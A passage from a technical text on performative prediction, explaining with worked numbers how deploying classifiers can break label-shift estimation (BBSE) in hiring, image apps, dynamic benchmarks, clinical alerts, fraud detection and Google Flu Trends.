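A certainty effect would make predictions from the curve less accurate. The wage benefit is the same at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 the skill raises the chance of getting the job from 64% to 96%, which is nearly certain. If people value that more than the rise from 4% to 36% at 0.8, more than 32% will acquire the skill, and the employer's prediction will be too low. Bracale and colleagues show that their method can tolerate some errors in the assumed benefit, but only if the skilled share still rises consistently with the assumed benefit. The employer could fix the problem by also trying thresholds near 0.2.

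The certainty effect would not affect BBSE, because it changes how many people acquire the skill but not the scores of skilled people. An employer can therefore estimate the current skilled share reliably and still predict the next one poorly.

### When workers train for the test

BBSE fails if workers can raise their scores without acquiring the skill. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.8, 32% of workers have the skill and a quarter of the rest take a test-preparation course. The course teaches them nothing useful for the job but gives their scores the same distribution as skilled workers'. Then 19.68% of applicants pass, and BBSE estimates that 49% are skilled.

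The mixture check from the previous section would not detect this error, because the new scores are exactly what the employer would see if 49% of workers had the skill.

The performance of the people the employer hires would be more informative. A skilled share of 49% implies that 90% of its new workers should be skilled, but only 59% are. The comparison is fair even though the employer sees only those who passed, because it selected them by score alone and the prediction is for people with those scores.

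Bracale and colleagues' version of the reverse causal model can accommodate test preparation in principle, because it assumes that the joint distribution of x and y is fixed given an action, and the action need not be the label. The employer could define three actions: acquire the skill, take the course, or do neither. It would need past data on the scores and skills of people who took each action, as well as features that distinguish the actions. In this example the score cannot separate skilled workers from those who took the course, but a work sample or a second test might.

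If the actions are broad enough, the model fits any kind of feedback. Bracale and colleagues note that an analyst could define each person's action as the pair (x, y), so that the distribution given the action could not change. But the analyst would then have to learn the whole distribution map from data. The useful assumption is that a few actions account for all of the deployed model's influence.

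P(x|y) can change even if nobody takes a course. In the Coate–Loury market, skilled workers who almost decided against training score like all other skilled workers. In reality, people who find training difficult might also learn less from it. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 discourages those people, whose training costs are between 0.32 and 0.50. Suppose that only 20% of them would have scored above 0.8, compared with 45% of the other skilled workers, which matches the original figure of 36% for both groups combined. Once the first group stops training, 45% of the remaining skilled workers pass, and BBSE would estimate a skilled share of 41% when the true share was 32%.

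This error is harder to detect from the performance of new workers. The employer would expect 86% of them to be skilled and find that 84% were, a difference the employer could not reliably distinguish from chance with only a few hundred hires. To detect the error, the employer would need to assess the skills of a random sample of applicants, including some who failed the test.

### When accuracy decides which classes appear

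A model can also change P(y) without changing any individual's label, by affecting which cases enter the data. Suppose an app identifies photographs as plants or fungi. It recognizes 90% of plants and 60% of fungi, and people send equal numbers of each. People learn that the app is bad at fungi, and half of those who would have photographed fungi stop using it. Fungi fall from 50% to 33% of the photographs.

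If those who left had the same kinds of photographs as those who stayed, this is label shift. The app now labels 26.7% of photographs as fungi, and BBSE gives (0.267 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 33%.

Developers can produce the opposite change when they collect new data. If they know the app is bad at fungi, they might commission extra photographs of them, making the class with the lowest accuracy the most common in the next dataset. Demirel, Kong and colleagues study this kind of performative label shift in *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity* (2024) and try to predict the next label rates before deployment.

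Their method leaves a pretrained network unchanged and adds a small adapter network. The adapter takes a summary of the model that a developer plans to deploy, such as its accuracy on each class, and predicts the label rates in the data that will follow. It then corrects the pretrained network's outputs with the usual importance weights. The adapter learns to predict label rates from earlier rounds of deployment, in which the developer saw both a model's summary and the labelled data that came afterwards. BBSE doesn't need earlier rounds, but it has to wait for new data to arrive.

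To test the adapter, Demirel and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of deployment on image and text classification tasks. They set the next round's label rates from the model's performance on each class, using a softmax function, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one. For instance, if the app recognized 90% of plants and 60% of fungi, a softmax that multiplies each class's error rate by five would make fungi 82% of the next photographs. If the uncorrected app gave a photograph a 50% chance of being a fungus, the corrected one would give it 82%.

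In two experiments with large shifts, the adapter improved accuracy by 3.31 and 4.25 points on average. Correcting with the true label rates would have improved it by 9.4 and 6.88 points, so the adapter achieved about 35% and 62% of the possible gain. Both corrections worked in the same way, so the adapter missed the rest mainly because its predicted rates were wrong.

Demirel and colleagues also used the adapter to choose between models. A model that does best on today's data may do worse than others on the data its deployment produces, especially if its errors are concentrated in a few classes. In a comparison of three models, the one that had looked best was no longer best after deployment, although the ranking did not completely reverse. In a comparison of eight models, the adapter's predicted ranking put two in the wrong order. Choosing a model may therefore require less accurate predictions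 of the label rates than correcting one, because small errors often leave the ranking the same.

According to the paper's Proposition 3.1, deployment leaves P(Y|X) unaffected, but the proof requires P(X|Y) to stay the same. When classes overlap and their rates change, P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) cannot both stay fixed. If P(Y|X) were unaffected, a calibrated network would need no correction and the adapter would make it worse, so the method makes sense only if P(X|Y) stays fixed.

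Demirel and colleagues drew every round from the same fixed pools of examples, so P(x|y) was guaranteed to stay stable in their experiments, as it was in the resampling tests of BBSE.

### When the cases that leave are not typical

Real users often respond to the app's mistakes on their own photographs rather than to its average accuracy on a class. Suppose that everyone whose photograph the app misidentifies stops using it, and everyone else keeps sending similar photographs. Of 500 people who photograph plants, 450 remain, and of 500 who photograph fungi, 300 remain, so fungi are now 40% of the photographs. The app identifies all the remaining photographs correctly, so it labels 40% as fungi, and BBSE estimates that the true share is (0.40 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 60%. The estimated share of fungi has therefore risen from 50% to 60%, although the true share has fallen to 40%.

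The opposite selection occurs in dynamic benchmarks, which Demirel and colleagues give as a motivation for their work. A dynamic benchmark is a standard set of test cases to which annotators keep adding new cases that current models get wrong, so that the test stays difficult. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe the usual procedure as a loop in which developers train a model, annotators collect its errors, and the organizers mix those errors with the earlier data before the next round.

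This makes the classes with low accuracy more common, as in the adapter experiments, but it also selects the hardest cases within each class. Annotators would collect 50 plants and 200 fungi from the app's original 1,000 photographs. Fungi make up 80% of this collection, but the app labels only the 50 plants as fungi, so BBSE would estimate that fungi make up 20%. If the organizers mixed equal amounts of the old data and the errors, the true share of fungi would be 65% and the estimate 35%.

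*Dynabench* (2021), which presents a platform for building dynamic benchmarks, notes that adversarial collection shifts the distribution. It recommends training and testing models on both adversarial and ordinary data. This is sensible advice for building a robust model, but mixing in ordinary data reduces the change in P(x|y) without removing it, as the app example shows.

Label errors make the problem worse over time. Shirali and colleagues show that when some labels are wrong, a dynamic benchmark increasingly concentrates on the mislabelled cases, since even a perfect model appears to fail on them. Suppose there are two possible labels, 2% of cases have the wrong one, and the model is equally likely to make a mistake on any case. Mislabelled cases make up 19% of the model's apparent errors when it misjudges 8% of cases, and 67% when it misjudges only 1%. The recorded "fungi" would then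 include many plants, so their features would no longer resemble those of the original class.

To keep P(x|y) stable, an organizer could use the model's accuracy to decide how many cases to collect from each class, then choose cases at random within each class. The adapter experiments simulated this approach. Choosing at random gives up much of the benefit of searching for difficult cases, so an organizer might prefer to keep a randomly chosen set for estimating label rates and a separate adversarial set for finding the model's weaknesses.

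## When acting on the prediction changes the outcome

Workers in the Coate–Loury market decided whether to train before they were tested, so their scores reflected the decision. A hospital that predicts which patients will deteriorate instead records their vital signs first, uses a model to turn these into scores, and then treats the patients with high scores. The treatment can change who deteriorates, but not the vital signs already recorded.

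Suppose the score flags 20% of patients. Under usual care, 40% of flagged patients and 5% of the others deteriorate, or 12% overall. The doctors then start treating every flagged patient early, which halves that group's risk. Per 1,000 patients:

| | Usual care | Early treatment if flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, do not deteriorate | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged, deteriorate | 40 | 40 |
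| Not flagged, do not deteriorate | 760 | 760 |

The deterioration rate falls from 12% to 8%. Among patients who deteriorate, the flagged share falls from 67% to 50%. Among those who don't, it rises from 13.6% to 17.4%, because this class now includes 40 people with alarming vital signs who would have deteriorated without the treatment. The treatment has changed P(x|y) in both classes without changing any patient's features.

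The pattern is different when a flu outbreak shrinks by the same amount. Suppose a symptom score also flags 67% of people with flu and 13.6% of everyone else, and the flu rate falls from 12% to 8% as the outbreak ends.

| | Before either change | After early treatment | After the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label rate | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| Share of patients flagged | 20% | 20% | 17.9% |
| Risk among flagged patients | 40% | 20% | 30% |
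| Risk among other patients | 5% | 5% | 3.2% |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.663 | 0.765 |
| BBSE estimate of the rate | 12% | 12% | 8% |

### Why BBSE still gives 12%

BBSE estimates the label rate from the share of patients flagged, which falls when the outbreak ends but not when the doctors treat people. For the hospital, the calculation is

π = (0.20 − 0.136)/(0.667 − 0.136) = 0.12

This is the old rate because, as with the bank's loan applications, P(x) hasn't changed. MLLS also gives 12%, because the old probabilities still average 12% (0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 5%).

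More patients would make the estimate more misleading. With 1,000 patients and known flag rates for each class, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 17%, which includes the true rate of 8%. With 10,000 patients, it narrows to between 10.5% and 13.5% and no longer includes the true rate.

Even if the hospital counted how many patients deteriorate, the label shift correction would not be valid. The odds rule would multiply everyone's odds by 0.64, giving flagged patients a 30% risk and the others 3.2%, when the true risks are 20% and 5%. The correction lowers the estimated risk for all patients, but only the flagged ones got the treatment.

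### How a successful score comes to look worse

After the treatment begins, the score's apparent sensitivity falls from 67% to 50% and its specificity from 86.4% to 82.6%. The AUC of a yes-or-no score is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so it falls from 0.765 to 0.663. A manager who saw only these figures might withdraw a score whose use prevents 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients.

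The AUC can also be written in terms of the risks in the two groups. If f is the share of patients flagged, r₁ their risk, r₀ the risk of the others and π the overall rate, then

AUC = ½ + f(1 − f)(r₁ − r₀) / [2π(1 − π)]

Treatment narrows the gap between r₁ and r₀ from 35 to 15 percentage points, which lowers the AUC. Treatment also lowers π, which raises the AUC by a smaller amount. A treatment that cut flagged patients' risk to 5% would prevent 70 of the 120 deteriorations and reduce the AUC to 0.5, the same as chance.

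Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a model can appear less accurate when clinicians act successfully on its predictions. In their hypothetical example, a model predicts which patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians prevent the drop by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

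The hospital's records have the same problem. Of the 160 flagged patients who don't deteriorate, 40 would have without treatment, but the records don't show which 40. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, call these treatments "confounding medical interventions" and warn that checking the model only on untreated patients can also mislead, because most of them had low predicted risks.

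### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

The hospital's prediction is self-defeating because it leads people to prevent the predicted outcome. The same score could be self-fulfilling, like the bank's prediction of default, if doctors took a flag to mean that a patient was beyond help. Suppose they withheld intensive treatment from flagged patients, whose risk then rose from 40% to 60%. The deterioration rate would be 16%, but BBSE would still estimate it at 12%, and the AUC would rise to 0.827.

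Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so in their example clinicians offer it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as predicted. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save such patients, but the records would not show it, because nobody in this group receives it.

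Self-defeating predictions make the features of the two classes more alike, and self-fulfilling ones make them more distinct, as they did for the bank's borrowers. A score that does harm by fulfilling its own predictions will therefore tend to have a higher AUC after deployment, so a high AUC is not evidence of safety.

### When a harmful model passes its test

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. They assume that the feature, the treatment and the outcome each have only two values. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, so one group's treatment changes and the other's does not. The distribution of the feature stays the same.

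Their main example concerns palliative radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical center treats everyone but wants to reduce overtreatment, since the therapy has side effects. It decides to treat only the patients with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate. People with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the new policy withholds it from the patients it helps and continues to overtreat the rest.

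Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60% of these survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 25% without it. After deployment, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68, while 75 more patients per 1,000 die within six months. An estimate of the survival rate based only on tumor growth would stay at 50%, although the true rate had fallen to 42.5%. The error could go unnoticed for longer than in the hospital example because the center has to wait six months to learn each outcome.

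van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if the outcome gets worse for either group. Under their assumptions, the change in AUC shows whether deployment did harm, provided one also knows what the model predicts and whom doctors treated before.

| The model predicts | Before deployment | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
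|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Everyone treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome, such as survival | No one treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Everyone treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | No one treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. Treatment changed only for patients with fast-growing tumors, who already had the worse prognosis. A higher AUC means the gap between the groups widened, which could only happen if these patients did even worse. If early treatment is new, the hospital belongs in the last row. Its AUC fell because the gap narrowed, so the high-risk patients must have improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC always moves in the same direction as the gap when only one group's outcomes change.

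That condition is easy to violate. Suppose early treatment does nothing for flagged patients, whose risk stays at 40%, but a nursing shortage raises everyone else's risk from 5% to 15%. The AUC falls from 0.765 to 0.625, and the last row of the table would wrongly classify the deployment as beneficial. A hospital that can calculate the AUC already has outcome records, so it should also compare each group's risk before and after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging models already deployed without a proper evaluation, and don't recommend it for evaluating new ones.

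The paper's definition of "self-fulfilling" also differs from the everyday one, because it depends on the AUC and not on whether people act on a gloomy prediction. If a hospital gives its few ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, those patients do better and the AUC rises. The prediction is then self-fulfilling in the paper's sense, and using it this way is beneficial compared with treating no one.

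### How extreme do the numbers have to be?

van Amsterdam and colleagues ran a numerical experiment to see whether harmful self-fulfilling models require unusual treatments. They generated outcomes from a logistic model, in which the feature, the treatment and an interaction between them each multiply the odds of the outcome. For every combination of values, they calculated the AUC and each group's outcomes before and after deployment.

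According to a preprint of the paper (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023), the feature multiplied the odds by between 1.1 and 2.5, and the treatment and interaction by between 0.4 and 2.5. The feature was present in 20% or 50% of patients. In about half of more than 4,600 combinations of these values, the AUC stayed the same or rose.

Many of those combinations involve a treatment that hurts everyone, which doctors would be unlikely to use. The main results therefore include only treatments that work on average. Harmful self-fulfilling models still occurred, including some where the treatment's effects did not differ greatly between the two groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse.

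The experiment used no patient data, and the share of combinations that produced harm depends on which values the researchers chose. It shows that ordinary effect sizes are enough to cause harm, but not how often hospitals deploy such models.

### Good calibration before and after

Calibration is not necessarily a better test than the AUC, even though it would detect the gap between the 40% predicted risk and 20% observed risk of the hospital's flagged patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, for each group, either the treatment did not change or changing it had no effect on the outcome. With one yes-or-no feature, each prediction corresponds to one group, so unchanged calibration means unchanged risks. If P(x) is fixed too, the joint distribution of features and outcomes does not change.

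They conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion is too strong if the treatment has drawbacks apart from its effect on the predicted outcome. In the radiotherapy example, the center could have withheld treatment from patients with slow-growing tumors instead. Survival and calibration would have stayed the same, but half the patients would have avoided the side effects, which was the purpose of the policy.

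The result also depends on having only two groups. Suppose the hospital's doctors treat flagged patients under 65 early, halving their risk to 20%, but regard older flagged patients as beyond help, and their risk rises to 60%. If the two age groups are the same size and both started at 40%, flagged patients' overall risk is still 40%. The score is still calibrated, its AUC is still 0.765, and BBSE's estimate of 12% is right. Yet the policy has harmed a tenth of the hospital's patients, and P(x|y) has changed if x includes age. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave for future work the question of harm to groups that the model doesn't distinguish.

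### The TREWS sepsis alert

The best-known attempt to measure such effects concerns the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine learning model that warns clinicians of possible sepsis. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) review the 2022 outcome study by Adams and colleagues and eight other studies of deployed systems.

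TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert went unconfirmed in that time. After adjustment for other differences, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.7–5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. That works out to mortality of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it. Patients with prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

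Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study estimates the benefit of responding promptly, not of installing TREWS. The prompt responses were also not randomized. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias because how quickly a clinician confirms an alert could depend on how clear the diagnosis is, how the illness is developing and how many staff are on duty. Patients with obvious sepsis on a well-staffed ward might have done better anyway. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) raises the same concern about residual confounding, though it considers the association clinically relevant.

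There is reasonable evidence for the first link in the causal chain. Feng and colleagues cite a related study in which the alerts made clinicians more likely to order antibiotics, and to order them sooner. The evidence was also enough for the US Food and Drug Administration to clear the system, as HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) reported in May.

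Prompt treatment after a TREWS alert can violate the label shift assumption only if the label is a later outcome, such as septic shock or death in hospital. The treatment cannot change whether a patient already had sepsis at the time of the alert.

### Stronger evidence from other alerts

A randomized trial in Taiwan comes closest to the example. As Taj and colleagues describe it, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict death. They randomly assigned 15,965 patients to usual care or to a group whose doctors received the model's report and a warning about high-risk patients. Within 90 days, 4.3% of patients died under usual care and 3.6% in the group with warnings. The difference was mainly among patients the model had classified as high-risk, whose hazard of death was 31% lower with warnings than under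 usual care (95% confidence interval 10–47%).

The two groups have similar ECGs on average because of randomization, and the warnings couldn't affect the ECGs because they came after the recordings. Estimating both death rates from the ECGs, using a confusion matrix from the usual-care group, would therefore give about 4.3% for each. That would be about a fifth too high for the group with warnings.

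Most alerts have not had such a trial, but an arbitrary threshold can provide some of the same evidence. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied the Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford Hospital. This model scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a score reached 65, the system alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and go through a checklist. A patient whose score reaches 65 is very similar to one whose score peaks just below it, but only the first gets the alert.

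The researchers fitted a line to the outcomes on each side of 65 and measured the gap between the two lines at that score, using 963 patients within seven points of it. The alert reduced the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, went to intensive care or had a cardiopulmonary arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8–20.1). There was no such drop in data from before the alerts began or from wards without them. In this reference's notation, P(y|x) fell abruptly at the score where people began to act, so patients just above 65 did better than patients just below it, even though the model had scored them as more ill.

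The estimate is imprecise, and the confidence interval includes zero if the analysis uses patients more than nine points from the threshold. The study detected no change in deaths, but the interval around its estimate of −0.4 points was wide, from −6.4 to 5.6. The outcome also partly records what clinicians do. If the bedside meeting replaced some calls to the rapid response team, the recorded rate would fall even if patients were just as ill.

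Two larger, nonrandomized studies that Taj and colleagues include found lower mortality. One compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient's risk score triggered a response from remote nurses with 28,462 stays with equally high scores at hospitals that had not yet introduced the program. Mortality within 30 days was 16% lower with the program. However, the 19 hospitals did not join in random order, and those with better staffing or computer systems may have joined first.

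The other study followed 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments before and after the introduction of an alert called COMPOSER. In-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model predicted from the earlier trend, but other improvements in care during the same period could have contributed. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse responded to the alert by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, which suggests the effect depended on someone acting.

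*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pools 18 studies of sepsis alerts and finds a 19% lower risk of death with an alert in place (95% confidence interval 9–29%). The evidence that alerts can change the outcome is fairly broad, but Taj and colleagues consider its certainty low for deaths. Of the four studies in their review that reported lower mortality, only the ECG trial was randomized.

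### A low AUC has other explanations

An external validation of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of health record software, covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of only 0.63. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its positive predictions were right. Successful treatment could explain results like these, as van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't explain every disappointing model.

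*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) gives a less favorable explanation, that the model had partly learned to detect when clinicians were already worried. Its reported performance of 87% fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

Successful treatment seems unlikely to explain much of a low AUC if few people respond to the alerts. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023. In the hospital example, halving the risk of 13% of flagged patients would lower the AUC from 0.765 to 0.755. This comparison is rough because the 13% and the validation study come from different settings, but a hospital should check how many patients received treatment before attributing a low AUC to successful treatment.

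### When the change is too small to matter

If nobody acts on a prediction, or if the action doesn't work, the outcome stays the same and so does P(x|y). Suppose a fraction a of flagged patients in the hospital get the treatment, which reduces their risk by a fraction e. The overall deterioration rate falls by 8ae percentage points, and BBSE's estimate is too high by the same amount. If all flagged patients get the treatment and it halves their risk, the error is 4 points. If a quarter of them get it and it reduces their risk by 20%, the error is 0.4 points.

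An error of 0.4 points would usually be harmless. The standard error of BBSE with 1,000 patients is about 2.4 points, and the hospital would need around 36,000 patients to reduce it to 0.4. The AUC would fall only from 0.765 to 0.757. The label shift assumption could therefore cause less error than sampling noise, at least until the hospital pooled data from many wards or years.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, derive a more general version of this result. In their setup, each outcome is a function of the features plus α times the prediction, and the features have a fixed distribution. A developer trains a predictor of outcomes on data collected under one deployed model, then uses it after a second model has replaced the first. For squared error, the extra loss is α² times the average squared difference between the two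 deployed models' predictions. If α is 0.1 and those predictions differ by 20 percentage points for everyone, the developer's predictions will be off by 2 points.

The extra loss is zero if predictions have no effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think this may be true of a model that people use only for description, or one whose owner has no economic power. The extra loss is also zero if the two deployed models make the same predictions. Even a strong effect causes no new error if it was already present in the training data and the deployment has not changed since.

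Real alerts sometimes have little effect on the outcome. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reports a trial of 13,631 hospital patients in which doctors received alerts about hearts that might be pumping too weakly. Within 30 days, 4.3% of patients died with the alerts and 4.5% without them, and the difference was not significant among high-risk patients either. But the confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.84 to 1.17, so the trial does not rule out an effect about as large as the 16% reduction in the 19-hospital study.

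The overall rate can also change little when the risk for a few people changes a lot. Suppose the hospital raises its threshold so that it flags only the 2% of patients with a 40% risk, and everyone else has a 5% risk. Treatment that halves the flagged patients' risk lowers the overall rate from 5.7% to 5.3%. BBSE's estimate of the overall rate would be off by only 0.4 percentage points, but the predicted risk for each flagged patient would be twice the true risk.

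## When people alter their features or labels are recorded selectively

A hospital that treats flagged patients changes y after x is recorded. Feedback can also alter P(x|y) without changing any y, either because people change x to get a better prediction or because an organization learns y only for the cases its model selected.

### Changing x to get a better prediction

Researchers call the first of these strategic classification. An institution deploys a classifier, and people who know or guess how it works alter their features whenever a better prediction is worth more to them than the alteration costs. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model of student success counts the books in the home. If nobody reads them, x has changed and y hasn't. (If the child does read them, y may change too, as it did for workers who acquired a skill before the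 test.)

When people alter their features, BBSE can wrongly estimate that P(y) has fallen. Suppose 2% of applications to open a bank account are fraudulent, and a classifier flags 80% of these and 5% of legitimate ones. Fraudsters then discover that the classifier relies on odd-looking email addresses, and half of the fraudsters it would have flagged switch to ordinary addresses.

| | Before | Fraudsters adapt | Fraud really falls |
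|---|---|---|---|
| True fraud rate | 2% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Fraudulent applications flagged | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Legitimate applications flagged | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All applications flagged | 6.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| BBSE estimate of the fraud rate | 2% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The bank sees the same share of flagged applications whether fraudsters have adapted or more than half of them have given up. If it uses the estimate to correct the classifier, it will put the risk of fraud in an unflagged application at 0.2%, when the true risk has risen to 1.3%. Honest applicants may adapt too, and if the classifier came to flag 4% of them instead of 5%, the estimated fraud rate would be −0.4%.

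To repair BBSE, the bank needs a new confusion matrix, which means investigating a random sample of recent applications, including unflagged ones.

Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, simulated this kind of adaptation using more than 500,000 real applications to a large retail bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They added an artificial group label and two artificial features that made fraud easier to detect in one group during the six months of training data. The features were useless in the two months of test data, as if that group's fraudsters had learned to evade detection.

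Of the 50 models the researchers trained, those that would have looked best without adaptation were neither the most accurate nor the fairest once adaptation occurred. These models relied so heavily on the two artificial features that they missed useful patterns in the real ones. The experiment can't show how quickly or completely real fraudsters adapt, because the researchers wrote the adaptation into the data.

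### A field experiment in Kenya

Sometimes people can alter a feature just by changing an answer. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite an experiment in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to seem poorer.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those that lenders there use to score borrowers. In some weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a given characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers had already measured these characteristics, so y was fixed.

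Some participants learned only what the app was meant to predict. Others also saw the formula, such as a reward for each outgoing call and a deduction for each text sent. Among those who saw it, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 39% among those who didn't. However, most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers measured the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics. With a standard formula, disclosure raised this error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. With a formula designed to anticipate manipulation, the error after disclosure was $4.13, or 9.3% above $3.78.

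The advantage of the second formula was statistically significant across all the characteristics together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone (p = 0.495). Phone use was a weak predictor to begin with, explaining about 3% of the variation in income. The experiment is good evidence that people will alter their features for modest sums once they know the rule, but the percentages could be quite different for a lender with a better model.

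### Anticipating the alterations

To design the second formula, the researchers had to know how cheaply people could change each behaviour. Their model assumes that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. If the formula pays β for each unit of a behaviour, a person's best choice is then

new x = old x + β/c

where c measures how costly the behaviour is to change. They estimated c by paying randomly chosen participants to do more or less of one thing at a time. It was about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so a reward of one cent each would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. The researchers then chose the formula that would predict best after people had responded to it. It gave less weight to some behaviours that were cheap to change and dropped others. To predict income, for example, it ignored the number of texts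 received, which the standard formula had used, and counted evening texts instead because they were harder to change.

The repair therefore requires an experiment, or some other source of information about costs. A survey would be cheaper, but when the researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each incentive, the costs implied by the guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured ones. A lender also usually sees each applicant once, whereas the experiment followed people for weeks. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) checks whether this matters by keeping one random week per person. The resulting costs were almost identical to the originals only after averaging over many such draws, and a real lender would have just one draw.

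Altered features can improve predictions. If the people a lender wants to reach can change a behaviour more easily than others can, the change helps identify them. P(x|y) has still changed, so BBSE would need new data even if the classifier had improved.

### Google Flu Trends

In the flu clinic, the arithmetic works because 80% of flu patients have fever with cough in every season. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used internet searches in place of symptoms. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, describe how it worked:

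1. Count how often people in each state made each of 50 million common searches every week.
2. Select the searches whose frequency best matched the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, according to the CDC.
3. Fit a line that predicts the log-odds of that share from the log-odds of the selected searches as a share of all searches.

Google Flu Trends makes an assumption similar to BBSE's, that a given amount of flu will always produce the same searches. The assumption failed in spring 2009, when a new strain, H1N1, started a pandemic. The correlation between the estimates and the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in its first wave. The correlation recovered in the second wave, but the estimates were still much too low. Over the whole pandemic period, they fell short by an average of 1.4 percentage points of doctor visits.

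People with flu-like illness were apparently searching for different things. Almost half the search volume in the original model concerned complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the CDC's figures in 2009, while searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well below the level the model predicted. Cook and colleagues suggest that the new strain's complications and the time of year may both have contributed. The CDC's figures could also have changed for reasons other than flu, since people with mild illness seem to have been quicker to see a doctor in the first weeks.

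Google refitted the model with data from the first months of the pandemic, and the new version relied mostly on searches about symptoms. Its correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.95 in the first wave, which was in the training data, and 0.99 in the second, which mostly was not. The mix of searches still kept changing. Searches for specific symptoms, such as fever, fell from 39% of the model's volume before the pandemic to 20% in the second wave, while searches for general flu symptoms rose from 30% to 38%. The total remained accurate because these changes partly offset each other. A coarse feature can have a stable distribution within a class even when the finer features that make it up do not.

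The next failure came in the winter of 2012–13, when the model substantially overestimated flu-like illness and placed the peak three weeks too late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. At one point its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Its estimates were also too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

### Who changed the searches?

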